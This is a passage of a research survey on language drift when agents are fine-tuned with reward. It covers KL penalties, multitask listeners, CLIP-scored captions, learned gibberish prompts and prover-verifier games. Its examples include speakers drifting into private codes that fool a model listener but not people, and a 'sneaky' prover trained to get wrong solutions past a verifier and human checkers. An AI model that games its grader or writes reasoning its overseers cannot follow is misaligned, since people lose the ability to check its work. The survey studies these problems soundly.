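The single pair came last by a wide margin, even though it was trained with the same slow transition from human dialogue to reward that Das and colleagues had used, and they reported no departure from English. The two studies used different networks, which may explain the disagreement. Both systems with extra partners brought the language back to about the level of imitation. All the reward-trained systems went through the same slow transition and trained for the same time, so neither the transition nor the training time can explain the gap between them.

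Training with several answerers protects against drift only if they react differently. If a strange string works with only one of three answerers, it is rewarded in a third of the games, while plain English is rewarded in all of them. But the three answerers began as copies of one pretrained model, so a string that worked on one would at first have worked on all. They then learned from the same questioner, which could teach them all the same shorthand. With enough training, the group could settle on a code that outsiders can't read and still earn as much reward as with English.

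Lowe and colleagues found some evidence that members of a population can understand one another better than they understand English. They used supervised self-play to train 50 agents on the same human captions, each from a different random start, and then trained a single new agent to imitate members of this population. With either 1,000 or 10,000 captions, the new agent could play with members it had not learned from, but the 10,000-caption version did significantly better with an expert English speaker. The 50 agents had not practised with one another, so their similarities came from their shared data and training method.

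A population is therefore most likely to drift together when its members start as copies, learn from the same partners and have little human text to train on. The 30 fixed listeners that Wang and colleagues combined carried less risk of drift, because they differed from the start and a speaker could not teach them a shared code. The growing collection of past partners that Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou used in 2021 can also help, as long as the older partners keep behaving as they did.

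### More tasks

A listener can also serve several tasks that need the same words for different purposes. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, prove that this can prevent drift in a very small game. A speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and the listener pushes one of the two buttons. Pushing red for the triangle and blue for the square earns the reward.

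Let *p* be the probability that the speaker sends "push red" for a triangle, and also the probability that it sends "push blue" for a square. Let *q* be the probability that the listener does what the message means in English. Up to a constant factor, the expected reward is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

because the pair succeeds if both agents follow English or if both reverse it. Training in very small steps changes the two probabilities at the rates

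d*p*/d*t* = *q* − ½ and d*q*/d*t* = *p* − ½.

Adding these shows that *p* + *q* − 1 changes at a rate equal to its own value, so it moves further from zero on whichever side it starts. If *p* + *q* is above 1, the pair ends up using English. If the sum is below 1, the pair ends up with the two messages swapped. A listener that starts at 0.7 mostly understands English, but with a speaker at 0.2 the sum is 0.9, and training reverses the listener's understanding.

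Now add a second game with the opposite reward, blue for the triangle and red for the square. Each game has its own speaker, with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ of sending "push red" for a triangle, and both speakers use the same listener. The rates become

d*p*₁/d*t* = ½(*q* − ½), d*p*₂/d*t* = −½(*q* − ½) and d*q*/d*t* = ½(*p*₁ − *p*₂).

If both speakers start at 0.2, the first mostly misuses the messages, but the second uses them correctly, because a triangle now calls for "push blue". Their effects on the listener cancel. The listener's own preference for English then decides the outcome. With *q* above ½, *p*₁ rises and *p*₂ falls, and the difference between them pushes *q* higher still. Until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1, the solution is

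*q* − ½ = (*q*₀ − ½) cosh(*t*/√2),

where *q*₀ is the listener's starting value. The speakers' starting values have dropped out.

The result holds only if the listener starts above one half and the two speakers start alike. If the speakers start at 0.2 and 0.6, both mostly misuse the messages, and a listener that starts at 0.7 falls below one half under the same equations. The two games must also have different rewards. If both used the first reward, two speakers at 0.2 would pull the listener in the same direction and reverse it, just as one speaker does. Jacob and colleagues add that their agents are the simplest possible, with a built-in assumption that different messages call for different actions.

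They then tried the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which a player gathers resources, builds an army and attacks an opponent's base. The speaker chooses one of 500 common human instructions, such as "attack with dragon", and the listener controls the units. Because the speaker can only send these instructions, its grammar can't deteriorate. The researchers first trained both agents to imitate human players and then rewarded them for winning. For multitask training, they made versions of the game that differed in which units were strong against which others. Each version had its own speaker, and three versions shared one listener.

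To look for drift, the researchers paired the trained listeners with speakers the listeners had never played with. One speaker had learned only from people, and the others had trained under different rules, called D, E and F. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Speaker and rules | One-task listener | One-task listener, three times the training | Multitask listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human imitation, original rules | 48.4 | 59.2 | 60.7 |
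| Trained on D, rules D | 74.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
| Trained on E, rules E | 57.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 |
| Trained on F, rules F | 73.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 |

The multitask listener's win rate was 12 to 15 percentage points higher than the one-task listener's, but it had played three times as many games in total. When both play the same total number of games, its lead falls to between 1.5 and 4.2 points. Win rates also depend on both understanding and fighting skill, so a listener that fights better will win more often even if it misreads just as many instructions.

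Jacob and colleagues therefore also measured how often the listener built the wrong unit when told to build a particular one. Summed over all unit types, these error rates came to 2.98 for the one-task listener and 1.98 for the multitask one, so multitask training reduced the drift by about a third. Some words drifted more than others. Spearmen were slightly stronger than swordsmen under the original rules, so a listener that built a spearman when told to build a "swordman" tended to win more often, and the reward reinforced the mistake.

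## KL penalties toward the pretrained language model, 2017–2026

Human text and imitation give the speaker examples to learn from. A KL penalty changes the reward instead. Developers keep a frozen copy of the pretrained speaker, compare its probabilities with those of the speaker in training, and subtract a cost that grows as the two move apart. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

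KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*m*) log [π(*m*) / π₀(*m*)],

where π(*m*) is the probability that the trained speaker sends message *m*, and π₀(*m*) is the probability under the pretrained one. Nobody can sum over all possible messages, so developers average the log ratio over messages the speaker has just sampled. If fine-tuning has raised a message's probability from 0.005 to 0.5, its log ratio is log 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

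### Captions, melodies and molecules

*Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) applied the penalty to agents that started from random weights and so knew no English. The speaker described a photograph to a listener, which had to pick it out of 128. A separate language model, trained on human captions of other photographs, served as π₀, so the penalty moved the messages toward English rather than keeping them from drifting away from it.

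The pair succeeded 95.65% of the time without the penalty and 52.51% with it. A listener trained on human captions also scored 52.51%, and Havrylov and Titov conclude that the penalised language communicated about as well as English. The penalised language also resembled English in how much the listener relied on the most important word in a message. Removing that word reduced the listener's confidence in the target by an average of 0.258 with the penalty and 0.193 without it, compared with 0.287 for human captions. But no person read the messages, and the researchers warn that words would probably not keep their meanings, so the agents might use "red" for blue.

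In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) pretrained a network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs, then rewarded it for following rules of composition. With that reward alone, the average log-probability that the original network assigned to the retrained network's notes fell to −3.65. This is a probability of about 0.026, roughly what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give. Networks trained with the original as a reference stayed above this level over three million training steps. They almost stopped repeating notes excessively, which had affected 63% of the original network's notes, and people preferred their melodies to the original's.

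One version added the original network's log-probability to the reward, much like the fluency reward in the translation game. It left out the KL penalty's other term, which favors variety. People rated its melodies about as highly as those from the best version with the full penalty. But the researchers sampled from both versions at random after training, which would have restored some variety.

In a second experiment, the model generated molecules written as strings of characters. It could earn reward with the single letter "N" or a long run of "C", so Jaques and colleagues added penalties for such strings. The trained model still favored simple molecules with many carbon atoms, and a drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Carbon was already common in the pretraining data, so staying close to the pretrained model did little to discourage these molecules.

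### From game rewards to human preferences

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights. People read four continuations of a text and chose the best. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 then trained on the reward

*R* = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)],

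where *x* is the opening text, *y* the continuation and *r* the reward model's score. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the pretrained model. The reward model occupies the place of a model listener here, since it reads each message on behalf of people.

Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to stop GPT-2 from producing text on which the reward model's scores were no longer valid. A fixed listener in a reference game is likewise unreliable on strings unlike its training data. The penalty also helped define the task, because the raters judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

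Runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different distances from the pretrained model. In some experiments the researchers therefore chose a target distance and let β adjust:

*e* = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2, and β ← β(1 + 0.1*e*).

When the KL divergence is 12 nats and the target is 10, β rises by 2% at each update. The target was 10 nats for cheerful continuations, which were 24 tokens long. Spread evenly, 10 nats is 0.42 per token, enough to make each chosen token about 1.5 times as likely as under the pretrained model. But the formula limits only the total, so all 10 nats could fall on a single token, turning a choice with a probability of 1 in 22,000 into a certainty.

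Raters preferred the model fine-tuned on 5,000 human comparisons to the original 88% of the time when judging which continuation was more cheerful, and 86% of the time when judging which was more vivid. In a test with an artificial sentiment reward, allowing a larger KL divergence from the original model increased the reward but made the text less natural.

In the summarisation experiments, the best-trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 98% of the time for news articles, and raters preferred those summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that many raters looked for copying because it was a quick way to check accuracy. The original GPT-2 already copied some of the time, so the penalty did little to discourage copying.

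### What the penalised speaker converges to

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) first consider training without a KL penalty. The optimal speaker puts all its probability on the message with the highest reward, even if the second-best message is nearly as good. They call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because any probability on another message lowers the average reward.

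With the penalty, the speaker maximises

*J*(π) = E[*r*(*m*)] − β KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*m*) { *r*(*m*) − β log [π(*m*) / π₀(*m*)] }.

Writing *r*(*m*) as β log exp(*r*(*m*)/β) brings both terms into one logarithm:

*J*(π) = −β Σ π(*m*) log [ π(*m*) / (π₀(*m*) exp(*r*(*m*)/β)) ].

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to one. Let *Z* = Σ π₀(*m*) exp(*r*(*m*)/β) be its total and define

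π\*(*m*) = π₀(*m*) exp(*r*(*m*)/β) / *Z*.

Substituting π\* gives

*J*(π) = β log *Z* − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on the speaker. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the optimum. It gives each message its pretrained probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the message's reward.

Suppose a speaker has three possible messages for a target picture shown with one distractor. Let π₀ be the pretrained language model's probability of a message, and *r* the model listener's chance of choosing correctly after receiving it. A clear sentence has π₀ = 0.6 and *r* = 0.7, a vague sentence has π₀ = 0.3999 and *r* = 0.5, and a private code has π₀ = 0.0001 and *r* = 1. A person understands the two sentences as well as the model does but has to guess which picture the code refers to.

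| β | Clear sentence | Vague sentence | Private code | Model listener right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 62% | 62% |
| 1 | 64.7% | 35.3% | 0.01% | 63% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 91.4% | 8.2% | 0.3% | 68% | 68% |
| 0.05 | 92.6% | 1.1% | 6.2% | 72% | 69% |
| 0.03 | 21.4% | 0.02% | 78.6% | 94% | 54% |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | under 0.01% | 99.8% | 100% | 50% |

As β falls, the speaker first drops the vague sentence, which helps both listeners. The code becomes more likely than the clear sentence when its extra reward, divided by β, exceeds the log of the ratio of the clear sentence's pretrained probability to the code's. Here the extra reward is 0.3 and the ratio is 6000, so this happens when β falls below 0.3/log 6000 ≈ 0.034. The model listener's success rises throughout the table, so it doesn't show when people stop understanding.

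The same calculation suggests which faults a given penalty can suppress. In the 2020 reference game of Lazaridou and colleagues, a right answer earned 2 points more than a wrong one. With β = 0.1 and a penalty on the whole message, that difference could offset a drop in log-probability of at most 20 nats. Without a penalty, their speaker's messages averaged 272 nats below the captioner's under a model that also received the picture, far beyond that limit. With the penalty, the gap was only about 3 nats, but a fluent sentence that puts Mike in the wrong place can fall within a gap that small.

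The optimum also doesn't show how long training takes to reach it. At the start, the speaker in the example tries the code in about one of every 10,000 messages. Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained models with the theoretical optimum and found a significant gap after two million continuations, though more training closed most of it. A short run can therefore look safe at a value of β where longer training would lead the speaker to use mostly the code.

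#### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret π\* as a Bayesian posterior. The prior is the probability the pretrained speaker gives each message, and the reward acts as evidence with weight exp(*r*/β). In the example, the prior odds are 6,000 to 1 in favor of the clear sentence over the code. At β = 0.1, the reward favors the code by a factor of *e*³, about 20, which leaves odds of about 300 to 1 for the sentence. At β = 0.02, the factor is *e*¹⁵, about 3.3 million, which changes the odds to more than 500 to 1 for the code.

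This reading connects the penalty with reranking. If the reward is the log of the listener's probability for the target, and β = 1, then π\*(*m*) is proportional to the pretrained probability of *m* times the listener's probability for the target. The noisy-channel reranker uses the same product, with its own estimate of the listener. Korbak and colleagues point out more generally that fine-tuning and choosing among a model's samples are two ways to approximate the same posterior.

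The researchers credit the posterior's form with keeping a model fluent and varied. The last rows of the table show the limit of that explanation, because those speakers are also exact posteriors. Under Bayes' rule, the model listener's success counts as evidence that a message is good, so the posterior will favor a private code if the listener rewards it. The researchers acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β.

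### Which model the penalty refers to

Lazaridou and colleagues cite Havrylov and Titov for their KL term, but the two penalties use different reference models and so can detect different kinds of drift. Havrylov and Titov used a language model that received no photograph, while Lazaridou and colleagues used a captioner that received the target image. People also confuse both penalties with a reward for likelihood under a general language model.

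Suppose a photograph shows a man on a rock, and the speaker writes "a woman is sitting on a rock".

A constraint that keeps messages likely under a general language model, like the fluency reward in the translation game, penalizes "man man rock" but not the swap if both sentences are equally common in English.

**KL to a model that sees no context.** Averaged over photographs *o*, this penalty has two parts:

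E[KL(π(*m* | *o*) ‖ *p*(*m*))] = *I*(*o*; *m*) + KL(π̄‖*p*).

Here *p* is the language model and π̄ is the speaker's overall mix of messages. The second part is zero if the speaker uses each sentence as often as people do. Consistently swapping two equally common words leaves that mix unchanged, so the swap again adds no penalty. The first part, the mutual information, is how much a message reveals about the photograph. It penalizes every informative message, including good English. Identifying one photograph among 128 with certainty takes log 128 ≈ 4.9 nats, and penalizing this information may explain part of the fall in success that Havrylov and Titov measured.

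The KL penalty can use a reference speaker that is given the same context as the agent. For example, a captioner given the photograph might assign the correct sentence a probability of 0.02 and the false one 0.0002. Switching to the false sentence then increases the penalty by log 100 = 4.6 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.46 points at β = 0.1. Information that the captioner would have given adds no penalty. Like the grounding reward, this penalty can only catch errors that the reference model can detect. Ziegler and colleagues' penalty is also of this kind, since their reference model receives the same opening text.

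| Constraint | Broken grammar | Swapped words | True sentence with a private meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under a general model | Detects | Misses if both are equally common | Misses |
| KL, no context | Detects | Misses if the overall mix stays the same | Cannot tell it from useful information |
| KL, same context | Detects | Detects if the reference model can see the error | Cannot tell it from a helpful choice of caption |

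The earlier code signals a scene's brightness with one of two true sentences, "Mike has a hat" or "Jenny is smiling". If the captioner gives each sentence a probability of one half, always sending the one the code requires incurs a KL penalty of log 2 = 0.69 nats, or 0.07 points of reward at β = 0.1, and raises the average reward from 0 to 1. A speaker that picked the only caption that truly distinguished the target would incur the same penalty. No value of β separates the two cases, because the penalty depends on the sentences' probabilities, not on how a person would interpret them.

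A private meaning can arise even when the speaker's KL divergence from the pretrained model is zero. If the pretrained captioner already mentions hats more often in darker scenes, a co-trained listener can learn to treat "hat" as a sign of darkness. The speaker's probabilities haven't changed, so the values of all three constraints haven't either, yet the listener now infers something from the sentence that a person wouldn't. This is consistent with the 2020 test, where the penalty recovered less than half of the success with people that was lost in fine-tuning.

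### Stopping early and resetting

A simpler way to keep an agent near the pretrained model is to stop training once its KL distance from that model reaches a limit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues that compared this with an explicit penalty. At the same KL distance, the penalty produced more proxy reward, the score from a model used in place of the real goal, but no more true reward. If the proxy is a model listener and the goal is a person's understanding, a higher score from the model listener at the same distance would not show that people understand the agent better.

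An idealised version of training helps explain why the two methods are so alike. Let each message's log-probability change at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward. Starting from π₀, the speaker after time *t* is then

π*ₜ*(*m*) ∝ π₀(*m*) exp(*t r*(*m*)).

This is the penalised optimum with β = 1/*t*. Stopping at *t* = 10 gives the β = 0.1 row in the table, and continuing to *t* = 50 gives the β = 0.02 row. Real networks share weights between messages and learn from random samples, so they follow this path only loosely.

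Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed in 2023, periodically resets the speaker's weights and adds no term to the training objective. The algorithm keeps a running average of the speaker's weights. At regular intervals, it replaces the speaker's weights with this average and then sets the average back to the pretrained weights. Because the average lags behind the speaker, each reset brings the speaker closer to the pretrained model while keeping some of what it has learned.

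### Whether training still needs the penalty

In early 2025, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* described the penalty as usually present when developers fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning. The paper proposed a variant that multiplies the penalty at each token by a power of the pretrained model's confidence, so that the model being trained can explore where the pretrained model was uncertain. This variant worked better than the ordinary penalty on addition problems.

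Weighting the penalty by the pretrained model's certainty might work less well for language drift. After "a man is sitting on", a pretrained model gives a fairly high probability to "a" or "the" as the next word, but its prediction of the noun after that is much less certain. The weighted penalty would therefore protect the grammar but constrain the content words less, and semantic drift happens in the content words.

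Direct preference optimization, a widely used alternative that learns from preferences without a separate reward model, builds the penalty in. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the starting point. Solving the formula for π\* for the reward gives

*r*(*m*) = β log [π\*(*m*) / π₀(*m*)] + β log *Z*.

If the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, the term β log *Z* cancels. Developers can then fit the log ratios directly to human choices, and β still sets the strength of the penalty for distance from π₀.

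Some reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers has moved away from the penalty. The original version of DAPO, a 2025 training method, omits it. One of Ziegler and colleagues' reasons for the penalty is weaker on these tasks, because a program can still check the answer to a sum correctly however strangely the model writes. The program does not check whether a person can follow the text leading to the answer.

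Training may also stay close to the starting model without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions with little KL divergence from the starting model, according to the summary in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026). The training is on-policy, meaning the model learns from messages it has just sampled, so it can only reinforce messages it already produces at least occasionally.

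The idealised equation shows how this could work. Suppose three messages always succeed and all others always fail, and the pretrained speaker gives the three probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0001. Training on success alone removes the failing messages and keeps the relative probabilities of the other three, so the speaker ends up using them about 66.6%, 33.3% and 0.03% of the time. Its KL divergence from the pretrained model is then −log 0.3001, or 1.2 nats, the smallest possible for a speaker that always succeeds. Supervised training on examples that all use the third message would raise the divergence to 9.2 nats.

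That protection depends on the three messages earning the same reward. In the earlier example, the private code earns 1 and the clear sentence earns 0.7, and training without a penalty always ends with the code. Training can stay close to the pretrained model when several solutions are equally good and still move far from it to reach a better one.

Sullivan and Koller make a related argument about novel tasks. They expect models to stay close to their pretrained language when a task only draws on behavior they already have, and to develop new language when it requires new behavior. They trained three small models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics problems, with DAPO and with supervised learning. To measure drift, they gave other language models part of a solution without the problem and recorded how often those models guessed the solution's final answer.

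The results fit the prediction. Qwen could already reach the answer in about 61% of cases before training, and its solutions were as easy to follow after reinforcement learning as after supervised training. Llama and Gemma started at about 8% and 3%, and reinforcement learning left their solutions harder to follow than supervised training did. But the experiment used only one dataset and three models, so something other than the novelty of the task could explain the difference between Qwen and the others. The readers were also small language models, not people.

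The same paper contains a proof that any limit on language drift limits the highest reward a model can reach. The proof does not apply to KL penalties in general, because it measures drift as KL(human language‖π), the opposite direction from the usual penalty. This distance is infinite if the model never produces some sentence that people might write. In the three-message example, a speaker that always sends the clear sentence never sends the vague one, so it is infinitely far from the pretrained speaker by this measure, but only log(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats away by the usual one. To be perfectly accurate, a model must never give a wrong answer, so the distance in the proof can grow without limit even while every sentence the model writes remains good English.

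Sullivan and Koller reply that a change in the answers alone still counts as drift. If a model writes the usual faulty reasoning on a problem that people tend to get wrong, and then gives the right answer, it has given that reasoning a new meaning. This is a fair point about such problems, but it doesn't show how much a particular limit would reduce the reward. Sullivan and Koller plan to test the trade-off experimentally in a later version of the paper.

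## Writing for a fixed pretrained model: captions, prompts and solutions, 2022–2026

The fixed listener in the 2020 reference game had learned English from captions of clip-art scenes. By 2022, researchers could use much larger pretrained models as listeners, such as CLIP, which had learned to match images with text from 400 million pairs. These models handle ordinary English well, and they can't adapt to a private code if their weights stay fixed. Researchers trained speakers to write captions, prompts and solutions to math problems for such listeners, and the resulting text varied widely in how easily people could understand it.

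### Captions scored by similarity

CLIP turns an image and a text into vectors, much as the grounding model in the translation game did. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, rewarded a captioner for the similarity between the two vectors:

CLIP-S = 2.5 · max(cos(image, caption), 0).

The goal was more detailed captions, because human captions in standard datasets often mention only the most prominent objects and captioners learn to do the same. The captioner trained on human captions for 15 passes through the data, then on a reward for another 25. BLEU and CIDEr both measure overlap with human captions. The table shows BLEU and how often CLIP ranked the right image first when given the caption.

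| Training | BLEU | Right image first |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 32.5 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr reward | 38.2 | 20.9% |
| CLIP similarity | 6.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIP similarity and grammar | 16.9 | 35.8% |
| Human captions | – | 29.5% |

The similarity reward produced captions that CLIP matched to their images more often than it matched human captions, but the reward also made the captions less grammatical. One began "several rows of planes parked outside a terminal window area with fog" and ended "motion position area motionn", and another ended "motion stance p". Cho and colleagues attribute these faults to CLIP's training, which taught it to match texts with images but not to model language.

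They therefore added a measure of grammar. They damaged copies of human captions by randomly repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. They then trained CLIP's text encoder, with a small network on top, to estimate the probability *g* that a caption was undamaged. The captioner's new reward was 2 · CLIP-S + *g*.

The airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal". The stray words are gone, and the caption adds "wet", which the CIDEr-trained captioner left out, but it wrongly places the airplanes on the terminal. Like the fluency reward in the translation game, the grammar score doesn't depend on the image, so it can't detect a false statement.

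Cho and colleagues showed people pairs of captions for 50 images and asked which was better. People chose captions from the model trained with both terms over the imitation model's 49.0% of the time, and chose the imitation model's 41.8% of the time. Against the CIDEr-trained model, the split was 51.0% to 30.8%. Cho and colleagues describe a strong preference on every criterion, but with about 500 judgments, the 7-point lead over the imitation model could be due to chance. On relations between objects, people preferred each of these two models almost equally often. People did not judge captions from the model trained on similarity alone.

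### Captions that have to single out an image

Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, made CLIP the listener in a reference game. Their captioner was ClipCap, which uses the language model GPT-2 to write its captions. CLIP compared each caption with the target image and 99 random distractors, and the captioner received the reward

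*R* = log [exp(*s*ₜ) / Σ exp(*sᵢ*)],

where *sᵢ* is CLIP's matching score for image *i* and *t* is the target. The researchers trained the captioner with REINFORCE and used no human captions at this stage.

In a test of the captions on people, each of 500 target images from the web was shown with nine similar ones. People found the target 36.2% of the time with the original captioner's text, 47.6% with the fine-tuned captioner's, and 42.8% with the human captions that came with the images. The standard error of a difference here is about 3 points, so the improvement over the original captioner is clear, but the lead over human captions is less certain.

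Those human captions were also a weak standard, because they came from text attached to images on web pages and many made little sense away from those pages. For one image, the human caption was "digital art selected for the #". The original captioner reproduced it exactly, and the fine-tuned captioner wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". Across the test set, the fine-tuned captioner's most characteristic adjectives were mainly colors, while the original captioner's included "biological" and "trendy".

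Fine-tuning lowered the captioner's BLEU against the web captions from 7.3 to 3.9, which is language drift by the usual measure. But it raised BLEU on MS COCO, whose captions the captioner had never seen, from 8.5 to 14.0. The captioner had moved from one human style toward another that describes images more plainly. A penalty for distance from the original captioner would have discouraged this useful change along with any harmful ones.

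The reward still allowed false details. One caption called a cartoon avatar a bird but also mentioned a pink nose, and the person chose the right image.

#### Why one reward damaged the text

The comparison with distractors may be part of the explanation. Suppose a caption scores 3 with the target and 1 with every distractor, and adding the word "motion" raises all of these scores by 0.5. A reward for similarity to the target goes up, so training favors the extra word. In the reference game, the factor *e*^0.5 appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The extra word increases the reward only if it raises the target's score more than the distractors' scores, which a meaningless word could still do by accident.

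The experiments don't isolate this cause. Dessì and colleagues also tried a similarity reward, and CLIP then found 85.2% of the targets in a validation set, compared with 86.2% for the reward above. They don't report how the similarity reward affected the grammar. They credit their captions' fluency to the pretrained captioner, which already wrote fluently. Their captions also ended at the first full stop, so no stray words could follow it, and they changed the weights in very small steps.

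When the researchers repeated the training with BLIP, a captioner that does not use CLIP, both retrieval and BLEU improved on photographs from Flickr. The gain therefore did not depend on the captioner and the listener both processing images the way CLIP does.

#### From matching to answering questions

Later systems use a language model as the listener. In *CapRL* (2025), a model that can't see the image reads the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the image, such as what color a frisbee is. Its accuracy is the captioner's reward. According to *CapRL*, captioners trained on a reward model's general judgment of quality can exploit the reward model's weaknesses by writing too much or too little. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the question-answering reward to video. *VCap* (2026) instead has a frozen model compare each caption with the image and give separate scores for correctness,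 completeness and text quality. The text-quality score serves the same purpose as the earlier grammar term.

### Prompts for a frozen language model

A prompt is text that steers a language model's output. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a speaker to write prompts for a fixed model. To classify a film review, for example, they gave the model RoBERTa-large the review, the prompt and a blank to fill. They counted the review as positive if RoBERTa gave "great" a higher probability than "terrible" in the blank.

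The speaker was a small frozen language model with one trainable component inserted, and it chose the two or five tokens of a prompt one at a time. Its reward was based on

gap = *P*(right label) − highest *P*(any other label).

If RoBERTa gave "great" a probability of 0.7 and "terrible" 0.3 for a favorable review, the gap was 0.4. The researchers multiplied positive gaps by a larger number than negative ones, so that getting an example right mattered more than increasing the model's confidence. They used 16 labeled examples per class and kept only the prompt afterward, discarding the trained component.

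Across seven datasets, the five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for prompts written by people and 69.5% for fine-tuning RoBERTa on the same few examples.

Many of the best prompts were gibberish. In a second task, GPT-2 had to rewrite a sentence to change its sentiment, for instance by turning a complaint about food into praise. One learned prompt for this task was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

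As with the fixed listeners in reference games, the reward did not favor readable text, and unreadable strings vastly outnumber readable ones. Deng and colleagues conclude that language models don't necessarily use prompts the way people do.

The researchers also restricted the speaker to fluent prompts for the rewriting task. The prompts' average perplexity under GPT-2 fell from about 254,000 to 82, and one of them was "I love my life (". The score for preserving the original sentence's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. Three prompts written by people averaged 64.2 on the same measure, so much of the loss seems to come from the restricted search and the five-token limit rather than from requiring readable prompts.

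People rated only the rewritten sentences, giving those from the learned prompts 4.80 out of 5 for fluency and those from human-written prompts 4.86. GPT-2's weights had not changed, so an unreadable prompt could still produce readable text.

#### Gibberish that works on other models

Deng and colleagues then gave prompts trained for one model to other models. The table shows some of their results for two-token prompts on film reviews, where guessing would give 50%.

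| Prompt trained for | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 88.2 | 89.9 | 75.4 | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.6 | 90.7 | 75.9 | 78.8 |
| GPT-2 small | 80.9 | 86.7 | 80.5 | 83.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.0 | 87.8 | 69.6 | 88.1 |

Prompts trained for small models worked at least as well on larger models of the same type, but prompts trained for large models often lost accuracy on small ones. With RoBERTa-large, the prompts trained for all four models scored higher than the human-written prompt, which scored 82.8%.

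This weakens a test that worked well in Wang and colleagues' shape game, where a second listener's failures exposed messages that worked only on the first. Here the second listener often succeeds with messages that people can't read. A high score with an unfamiliar model shows that both models respond to the text similarly, but people may respond differently.

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for passages that carry information. The researchers searched for garbled versions of ordinary passages that several models could translate back, then asked models questions about the garbled text. Models kept 82.0% of their normal accuracy on one set of simple questions and 61.6% on a set of math problems. A captioner rewarded only for a language model's correct answers could therefore in principle earn much of its reward with captions that people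 can't understand.

### Solutions for a weaker model to check

A solution to a math problem has to let someone else check the answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school problems. They first rewarded a model only for the right final answer. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible.

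*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that people given 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on more optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. No listener had read the model's reasoning during training.

The researchers then added a verifier, a much smaller model that reads a solution and scores how likely it is to be correct. The speaker, called the prover, plays two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that the verifier also accepts. Training proceeds in rounds:

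1. Collect correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. Train a verifier, starting from its original weights, to score the correct solutions higher than the incorrect ones.
3. Hold the verifier fixed and train a prover, also from its original weights, in both roles.
4. Add the new prover's solutions to the collection and repeat.

The verifier is therefore a fixed listener within each round. A trick that fools it in one round becomes an example of a wrong solution in the next.

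The prover writes several solutions for each problem and role, and the reward for each solution depends on how its score compares with their average. The table gives the reward for a solution that scores 2 points above the average and for any solution at or below the average.

| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 points above average | +2 | −2 |
| Incorrect, 2 points above average | −2 | +2 |
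| At or below average, correct or not | −1 | −1 |

A correct solution that fails to convince the verifier is penalized even in the helpful role, so being right isn't enough.

In the main human test, 75 people made about 16,000 judgments. Over successive rounds, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they judged the original model's, and the prover had kept about half of the accuracy gained by training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax.

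The training thus preserved the clarity that the original model had learned from human-written mathematics but did not improve on it. The test also did not compare provers of equal accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but more readable, though they knew of no principled way to choose when.

They also report that people found the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot in later rounds. This finding is weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month. The researchers suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results.

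#### Learning the style instead of the mathematics

The two roles could also have given the verifier a private convention. If helpful solutions always began with "First" and sneaky ones with "We", the verifier could score them by that word without checking any arithmetic. In the first round, a very small model could learn to tell almost perfectly which role had produced a solution, but by the last round it could do little better than guess.

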